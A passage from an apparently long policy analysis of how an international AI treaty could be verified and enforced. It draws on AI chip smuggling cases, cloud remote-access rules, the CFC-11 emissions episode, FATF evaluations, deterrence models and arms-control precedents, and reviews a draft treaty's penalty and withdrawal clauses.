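The criminal cases are better evidence of how chips escape than the market estimates are, though most of the allegations remain unproven. In the largest case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and sent many of them on to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The accused include a co-founder of the server maker, Super Micro, and a sales manager in its Taiwan office. Super Micro itself is not a defendant, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

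In a smaller case, the owner of Earthmade Computer allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In a third, the owner of Hao Global admitted smuggling offences. *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* (Real America's Voice) gives the dates. Federal authorities charged four people who allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

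| Case | When | Alleged quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers widely believed to be Super Micro's | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 | Three people charged in March 2026, one guilty plea in October |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested by October 2026 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025, two more people charged by December |
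| Janford Realtor | From 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Four people charged in November 2025 |

In most of these schemes, a buyer lied about who would use the chips, and the chips then passed through a country where the purchase looked ordinary. Both kinds of leak are evasion, and both depend on nobody tracking the chips after their first sale.

In the $2.5 billion case, a Commerce Department officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to see servers that the Southeast Asian company had supposedly stored there. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that brokers had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working dummies. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would probably have exposed the dummies, since they can't run a test program. Sending more inspectors to do the same job would not have helped. An AI agreement should give its inspectors the right to switch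 on and test randomly chosen servers.

The cases also give a rough idea of how long enforcement takes. The Earthmade arrest came at least 21 months after the last alleged shipment, the first charges over the $2.5 billion about ten months after the spring 2025 shipments, and the Hao Global plea five months after that scheme ended. Investigators often know earlier than the public does. According to Epoch AI, BIS had stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment. But anyone who had started a two-year split training run on chips from the Earthmade shipments would have been close to finishing it by the time of the arrest.

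In at least one case, the sentence was light. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Renting chips instead of importing them

These estimates all exclude chips that Chinese companies use without importing. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent time on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and train a model from its own offices. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. This was a clear case of avoidance, because the controls were meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, who could get round them openly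 and, in general, lawfully.

BIS now maintains that its old rules already required an exporter to get a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive "clarification". BIS has invited companies that read the rules more narrowly to report themselves.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on the same processing score that the chip rules use, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips that are already installed, and data centres that were already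 serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, which reverses exporters' previous incentive not to ask.

The limit suits the American aim of keeping the largest training runs out of reach, but it would be too loose for a strict treaty. At the training speed used earlier, 750 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, so a Chinese company could legally rent enough computing power to break the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year.

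The rule adds together data centres that work as a single unit, much as the draft treaty does with clusters. A customer who rented from several unrelated providers and linked the sites itself would probably break the rule, but each provider would see only its own part, so someone would have to compare their records to detect it. The rule requires monthly reports on some chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but these cover what American-owned companies receive, not how much computing each customer rents.

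The rule may also exceed BIS's legal authority. BIS had asked Congress to give it this kind of power through the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the text. The gap had been open for four years when the government acted.

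### Other repairs, and a change in the other direction

The main proposal against smuggling is to make chips report their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive was insisting that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them. Such checks would make smuggling harder for the brokers in these cases, but that doesn't establish how well they would resist a government with physical control of the chips.

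The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill was also to include the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, along with remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe it as permanent.

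Nvidia had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show auditors where their processors are.

The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill went to the House in May 2026, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would suit a trade in which many middlemen know about the smuggling and want money.

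While Congress was working on these repairs, the administration was loosening the controls. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and began deciding case by case. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. That is almost twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over the previous two years. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China.

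Trade talks with China led BIS to suspend another repair to the controls. BIS blacklists individual companies, and in September 2025 it also applied the restrictions to any firm that blacklisted companies own by half or more. Six weeks later it suspended this rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a further extension of the suspension. A blacklisted company can therefore still buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list.

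A government can relax its own export controls whenever another goal matters more to it. A treaty could require the other parties to agree before any party relaxed a rule, which might prevent a larger leak than inspectors could, however many there were.

### Would a treaty leak as much?

On the face of it, this experience counts heavily against strict proposals. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is enough for 8,750 clusters of that size. Even one of the smallest cases in Epoch AI's list, a Shenzhen merchant with 60 older chips, had the equivalent of 19 H100s, which would exceed the limit. Epoch AI puts the Janford Realtor case at 400 A100s, equal to 126 H100s. If kept in one place, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months.

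Smuggling also does not cost much. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones and arrived within weeks, while Epoch AI thinks they can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even if prices doubled, the hardware for Rahman's two-site run would cost about $3.2 million instead of $1.6 million, which would not deter a government.

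The same leakage does much less damage to an agreement with a high limit. Smugglers mostly sell in small lots, and one vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Passing 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes close to 100,000 H100s working together, so a violator would have to combine hundreds of such orders or smuggle in several very large shipments. The controls have also slowed China somewhat. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips but not what its companies rented abroad. A government that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate that much leakage, but it is too much for a ban that someone could break with 32 of the world's roughly 20 million chips.

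Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that export controls are a poor model for one. China wants the chips, allows people to sell them and keeps American investigators out. If it joined a treaty, it would ban the trade and admit inspectors, so smugglers would face police at both ends of the route. Enforcement by six officers across half of Asia also doesn't show what a properly funded inspectorate could do.

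This reply works for private smuggling but not for cheating by the Chinese government, which would still control the ports and the police and could stop sellers from advertising. Researchers can estimate today's smuggling only because the market is fairly open, and a state programme that bought chips quietly would leave no listings to count. The export cases also can't show how well inspectors would catch cheating by the United States, which could take chips from its own suppliers without moving them through customs.

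The argument about factories is stronger. In the cases described here, the chips left the manufacturer legally and were diverted later. Inspectors would close that route if they recorded each chip at the factory and followed it through assembly and shipping into a monitored data centre. The intermediate steps matter because the largest case allegedly involved people at the company that built the servers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes a similar system for the existing controls, with certified distributors and approved shipping companies that report to BIS.

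The present rate of smuggling is therefore not a reliable forecast for a treaty, though we can't assume that China's signature would bring the rate close to zero. The export controls do show that a system that relies on sellers to vet their customers will leak, and no country has yet controlled these chips as tightly as a limit of 16 would require. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are also probably in China already. Their owners have good reason not to report them, so the agreement should offer an amnesty to anyone who declares them before the first inspections.

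## Checking whether governments can enforce the rules at home

A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to control the companies, provinces and agencies under it. National regulators would do much of the daily work of an AI agreement, such as licensing developers and punishing offenders, even if there were a large international inspectorate. A tester therefore has to examine those regulators too. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer, shows how national enforcement can fail and how outsiders can find out.

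### The banned gas that reappeared

Manufacturers once used a gas called CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol has banned almost all new production since 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen instead.

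The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but more slowly since 2013, according to *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. Nature removes about 2% of it each year, as Associated Press (2018) reported, so scientists can calculate emissions without asking anyone:

yearly emissions = natural removal − yearly fall in the amount in the air

The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and natural processes remove about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have emitted the other 50,000. If it falls by only 37,000, emissions are 13,000 tonnes higher. Montzka's team estimated an unexpected increase of that size, give or take 5,000 tonnes, according to the European industry body EFCTC.

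This calculation shows that someone is emitting the gas but not where. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 levels jumped when the wind blew from certain directions. They used weather models to work out where the air had come from, and combined years of readings into a map. Much of the increase came from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,000 (±4,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Journalists and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

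The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, and emissions from the region fell between 2017 and 2019. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, although the publicity alone may have deterred some users. Officials reported finding little of the gas compared with the measured emissions, so outsiders still don't know who made most of it.

About five years passed between the first slowdown and the published finding. An extra 13,000 tonnes is only about 0.3% of the CFC-11 in the air, and changes in air circulation can look similar, so scientists needed several years of data. The protocol had no inspectors and relied on governments to report production, which illegal factories don't declare. Few stations could pinpoint emissions from western China, India, Africa or South America. On the central estimates, eastern China accounts for 7,000 of the 13,000 tonnes, so nearly half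 of the increase was never traced.

The delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly. EFCTC said that even continued emissions at that level would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery, though the atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch told the Associated Press that they would threaten it. A similar delay could be too long for an AI agreement, because a forbidden training run could be over in weeks.

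Training also leaves no trace comparable to that of CFC-11. The gas spreads through the atmosphere and stays there for about 50 years, so scientists in South Korea could measure Chinese emissions without Beijing's permission. The records of a training run stay in the developer's building, where the developer can alter or delete them. The nearest equivalent is a comparison of the number of chips made with the number located, but it doesn't show where the missing chips are or how they have been used.

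### A hostile look at Chinese enforcement

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. It relies on politically independent national regulators that could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. A participant in a red-teaming event run by Apart Research found several ways this arrangement could fail in China.

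In the first scenario, the regulator gives way to political and commercial pressure. It begins by following the treaty, then lets a company under-report one training run and pass a weak test on another. Eventually a developer is close to building a forbidden system, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it. The reviewer's examples include failed attempts to regulate China's power sector independently in the early 2000s and the planned share sale of the financial company Ant Group in 2020. Ant Group is an odd example of weak regulation, since the authorities blocked what would have been the world's largest share sale two days before trading was to begin. But it does show that strict enforcement can depend on what the leadership wants at the time.

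Local officials are another weak point. They are rewarded for growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from regulators in Beijing. During a national clean-air campaign from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Scientists later traced the CFC-11 to the same two provinces.

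Companies' internal checks can fail too. The reviewer imagines a developer that does parts of a forbidden project on smuggled chips while its own safety committee certifies that everything is legal. The precedent is the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and whose internal oversight was too weak to stop it.

The reviewer recommends asking for competence and transparency rather than independence, which China's political system won't provide. China's nuclear power regulators work inside Party-led ministries, but the IAEA also carries out inspections there. A treaty could offer local officials equipment and training, which would give foreign experts a polite reason to visit and see what was going on.

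The examples are plausible but hand-picked, and without a comparison they can't show that China is unusual.

### The same failures in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX. The plane's software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. This is much the same failure as the reviewer's first one, but it happened in a country with independent courts and a free press.

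American states can also block compliance with a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans facing execution that they could get help from their consulate. It ruled that American courts must review their cases. President Bush told the state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that he had no power to order this, and Texas executed one of the men that August. Congress could have passed a law to make the states comply. An auditor should therefore check whether an American commitment on AI is backed by legislation or only by a president's promise.

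As for companies deceiving regulators, Volkswagen did so for years on both sides of the Atlantic.

None of these failures is unique to China, but countries also differ in how easily outsiders learn of such failures, and that may matter more. Congress could force Boeing and the FAA to hand over documents and then publish what it found, whereas exposing the CFC-11 emissions took foreign measurements. But Congress investigated Boeing after the crashes, and for AI that could be too late.

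The United States could repeat the aviation mistake in AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic modelled his plan on the FAA, although it would require third-party tests (Tech Policy Press, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, 2026). Companies have expertise that governments need, but an auditor should ask who pays the regulator, who appoints its staff, and whether it has ever stopped a major company from doing something profitable.

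### Judging governments instead of companies

An international body could address these weaknesses by evaluating how well each government regulates its companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done this for money laundering since 1989. According to *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow FATF's 40 recommendations, and officials from other countries evaluate how well each jurisdiction does so.

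Evaluators compare the country's laws and institutions with each recommendation, and since 2013 they have also judged whether the system works in practice (Brown, 2026, *Intelligence back into FIUs*). To do this, they rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers and confiscates their profits. In the round that began in 2013, a "low" rating on six of the 11 outcomes was enough to start a review that could end with the country on a public list.

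The FATF's "grey list" names countries under increased monitoring, and its "black list" names the worst cases. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria, while Iran stayed on the black list, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

Listing seems to affect governments. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime.

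However, passing a law does not always stop the crime. RUSI's *Beyond Integrity* (2026) argues that the present system of financial compliance "has proven ineffective" and should concentrate on reducing harm. According to Brown, FATF president Giles Thomson said in 2026 that the global system needs to become more effective. Standards also vary in practice, and Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that criminals can choose the countries where enforcement is weakest. An AI developer could also choose a country for its weak enforcement.

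The best test of box-ticking so far was a kind of red-teaming. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked about 3,700 firms around the world to set up companies whose owners would be hard to trace. The rules required the firms to check customers' identities, but in nearly half of the replies the firm did not ask for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Many of the havens had been under strong pressure from international blacklists, which suggests that the FATF's pressure can work, but the richest countries had not faced the same pressure.

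In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on preventing the misuse of companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies disclose their owners, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. An AI agreement would have to deal above all with the United States and China, the countries that would be hardest to discipline by listing them.

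### Trager's proposal for AI

Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a similar body for AI in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026. A summit declaration could create it within months. Members would agree on safety standards, write them into their own laws, and trade AI technology only with countries that met them. The standards could require outside safety tests and ban models that pose serious biological risks. They could also allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process.

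Trager points out that the body could read American laws and executive orders to check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It could also collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and from leading developers that agree to share it. It wouldn't send inspectors into companies.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already described the idea in more detail. In one version, national regulators would license models trained above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres above a size such as 1,000 advanced chips. The international body would certify countries using an assessment of outcomes like the FATF's. This arrangement gives countries with leading developers less reason to fear that inspectors will steal industrial secrets, but the body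 may have to rely on a regulator that the industry has captured.

The two example thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with just under 1,000 H100s would need no licence, but it could reach the model threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the data centre operator would have no licence requiring it to report an unlicensed run. Trager and colleagues suggest considering total computing power and the links between chips, which would make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a data centre, but the simplest fix is to lower the data centre threshold.

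Trager's comparison with banks is also limited. A bank that reports a suspicious customer is usually reporting someone else, whereas Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so they would be reporting on themselves. The 2023 proposal leaves out AI that governments build for sensitive purposes such as military and intelligence work. Trager accepts that a standards body could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

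He wants the United States and China to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They may not join without this, but it would let each of them veto a finding against itself. The body could reduce this problem by letting evaluators publish their reports without the members' approval, even if listing a country still needed consensus.

Other countries might start without the United States and China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree an AI "pact" at its November 2027 summit in Manchester, though few people know what form it would take, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Such a body could still press American and Chinese companies that want to sell to its members, but it could not evaluate the American and Chinese regulators, which matter most.

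### Evaluating what regulators actually do

It is easier to check what a country's laws say than whether it enforces them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses only public information to assess how ready countries such as Brazil, China and India are to govern advanced AI. Its indicators include whether laws are in force, whether a country takes part in setting international standards, and whether it corrects problems that audits have found. The last of these is closer to a test of enforcement. But public documents would not have revealed that FAA managers depended on Boeing, and the United States had scored far above the world average in international audits of aviation oversight.

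Evaluators could learn more by posing as customers, as the shell-company researchers did, and trying to rent more computing power than the rules allow. They would do this with the government's general consent but without warning the regulator or the companies. They would need many attempts, because if providers refused 18 out of 20 requests, the true refusal rate could be from about 68% to 99%. They could also follow real complaints to see how long the regulator took to act and whether anyone overruled its staff.

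A good evaluation result would not stay reliable for long. The FATF now plans to evaluate each country about every six years, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in days. An AI agreement could require a new evaluation whenever a government cuts the regulator's budget, dismisses its head, or moves its powers to a ministry that promotes the industry.

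## Testing the incentives and the response to a violation

Even with good inspectors and honest regulators, a government may cheat if it expects to gain more than it would lose. A tester has to estimate what a government could gain by cheating, what penalties the others could impose if they found out, and whether they would impose them.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a party gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, loses L if the others catch it, and expects them to catch it with probability p. On average, cheating is worth

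(1 − p)g − pL

Complying is worth zero on the same scale, so cheating doesn't pay when

p > g/(g + L)

If the gain g is 100 and the loss L is 50, the other parties need a more than 67% chance of catching the cheat. If L is 400, they need more than 20%. Heavy penalties can make up for weak inspection, but only to a degree. The cheapest split training run described earlier had about a 2% chance of discovery, so the loss would have to be more than 49 times the gain to deter it.

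A violator's loss includes any benefits of the agreement that the other parties would withdraw, such as trade or permission to keep using AI chips. Inspections can also reduce the violator's gain. For example, a developer who has to split a training run into small hidden pieces pays more and ends up with a weaker model. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) sets out a framework that includes both the chance of detection and the value of the evasion to the violator.

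Mistakes make deterrence harder. If an honest party has a chance f of suffering the same penalty because of a false alarm, complying is worth −fL instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p > (g + fL)/(g + L)

If L is 400, a 5% chance of wrongful punishment raises the required detection probability from 20% to 24%, and a 20% chance raises it to 36%.

### Where the formula fails

The table starts from a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, then changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that a cheat who escapes punishment keeps the gain.

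| What changes | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The gain rises to 10,000 | 96% |
| The loss falls to 10 because the cheat has become too strong to punish | 91% |
| The others punish only half of the violations they find | 40% |
| The others punish only one in five | No probability is high enough |

An advanced AI system might both raise the gain from a violation and lower the loss. If the system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the other governments could no longer impose the penalty they had threatened.

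Governments that detected a violation would have to act before the system was finished. Take a site with 1,000 H100s, which needs 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing the run, with each day equally likely, and governments need 20 days to agree on a response and carry it out. The response would come in time only if inspectors noticed the run in the first nine days, and the chance of that is about 28%. That would deter a cheat who stood to lose 400, but not one who stood to lose 50.

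A test of the incentives should use the potential violator's own estimates of the risks and gains. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in building it, while one who expects to rule the world with it may accept almost any risk. Nobody can measure these beliefs well, so a tester should try a wide range of estimates and report which ones make the agreement fail.

### After detection, what?

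Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain even if caught. In January 1961, while test-ban negotiators were arguing about inspection quotas, he asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection.

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. One kind, restorative measures, returns the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. These measures deter poorly, because a cheat who fails is no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With only restorative measures, L in the formula is close to zero, so even a small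 chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

Punitive measures go further and leave the cheat worse off, but the country that takes them has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would keep this up for long, because they would care more about other policies and the public would soon forget the violation.

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools, including specialised treaty bodies and a more active Security Council. But large treaties had made it harder to find countries willing to punish a cheat. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little in Iraq's.

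**North Korea.** In 1992 the IAEA found that samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of its plutonium production. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The United States instead offered fuel oil and two new reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production and stayed in the treaty. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had played an important part in this outcome, according to Roberts.

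That arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. The Security Council took no action against the withdrawal. It imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, and North Korea kept building weapons.

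The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, later claimed that the missile's range was just under the 500-kilometre limit, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the argument.

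Diplomacy and sanctions on Russian companies did not change Russia's position. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and the next year it also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, as HCSS (2024) notes. Leaving the INF Treaty was a restorative response because it let the United States develop the same kind of missile as Russia, but Russia kept the missiles it had already built.

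Some responses to violations have worked. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, by the American think tank NIPP, compares four cases, including a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, in a place where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the radar came down, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. But Moscow wanted the new treaty, and the radar was still unfinished six years after its discovery, whereas a forbidden AI training run would leave far less time to respond.

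### Inspections that could help an attacker

Better inspection makes cheating less attractive, but a state may refuse it even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model of two rivals to explain why. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter one state from cheating, but not so much that the other could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if

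lowest detection probability that deters cheating ≤ highest that is safe to allow

Suppose a state thinks that any inspections with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would expose its defences. If deterrence requires a 67% chance of detection, no agreement will work. If heavier penalties reduce the required chance to 20%, inspections with a 20% to 50% chance of detecting cheating would satisfy both sides.

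In the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military value beyond whether a side was complying, the two sides could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see any violation immediately and respond just as it would have without an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Iraq could not remove their suspicion without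 endangering Saddam.

Better inspection design can sometimes overcome a state's reluctance to admit foreign inspectors. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories. Later they proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviets also came to think that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it.

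The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the conflict between transparency and security may not have caused all of that spending, since domestic politics or hostility may also explain some of the failed negotiations.

For AI, how serious the problem is depends on the data centre. Satellites can already see the largest commercial ones. Inspectors at commercial sites might learn trade secrets or help a rival steal a model, but they would usually learn little about military defences. Data centres that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies are much more sensitive, and a state that wanted to hide forbidden work would have good reason to put it there. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows less intrusive checks at these sites, which makes the treaty easier for states to accept but makes violations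 there harder to detect.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. The draft treaty's international technical body must instead give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. Each government would therefore get details of the other's data centres that a neutral inspectorate could withhold. Because the draft also permits military strikes on AI hardware, a complete declaration of a country's chips could serve as a list of targets.

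Restricting civilian use would make some secret work easier to spot. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones, but this would have damaged their economies. Switching off AI data centres would also simplify monitoring, but it would do enormous harm to everyone who uses them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dilemma for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

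### Do treaties with enforcement work better?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which reviewed 224 studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under drafters' control that seemed able to improve results in these less successful fields.

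This evidence supports putting penalties into an AI agreement, but it can't show how much they would help. Countries choose which treaties to join, so those that accept enforcement may be the ones that already intended to comply. Trade treaties may also succeed because a country that breaks one risks losing access to markets, a penalty few security treaties can impose. The studies compare measurable outcomes across many countries, a method that works better for tariffs than for secret weapons programmes. And an average can hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which did phase out most ozone-damaging gases.

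### The draft treaty's penalties

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that suspects a violation first asks the accused for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the executive council can examine the evidence. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

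Actions such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI facilities are supposed to be a last resort, after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. In an emergency, a country can skip these milder steps. The country that acts must limit harm to civilians, explain its purpose publicly, and stop once the danger has passed.

The draft allows five days for an answer, which is quick by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten. But a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in about three days, before its answer is due.

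The voting rules are a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so the United States or China could veto a visit to a suspicious site on its own territory. The draft partly addresses this by letting any member take protective action, which the council reviews afterwards, if it has "credible evidence" of dangerous work. Two rivals could therefore find it easier to attack each other's data centres than to get an inspection approved. Drafters could reduce that risk by denying the accused country a vote on inspections.

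### Leaving the agreement or never joining

The draft lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons required six months. During the year, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for such a demand.

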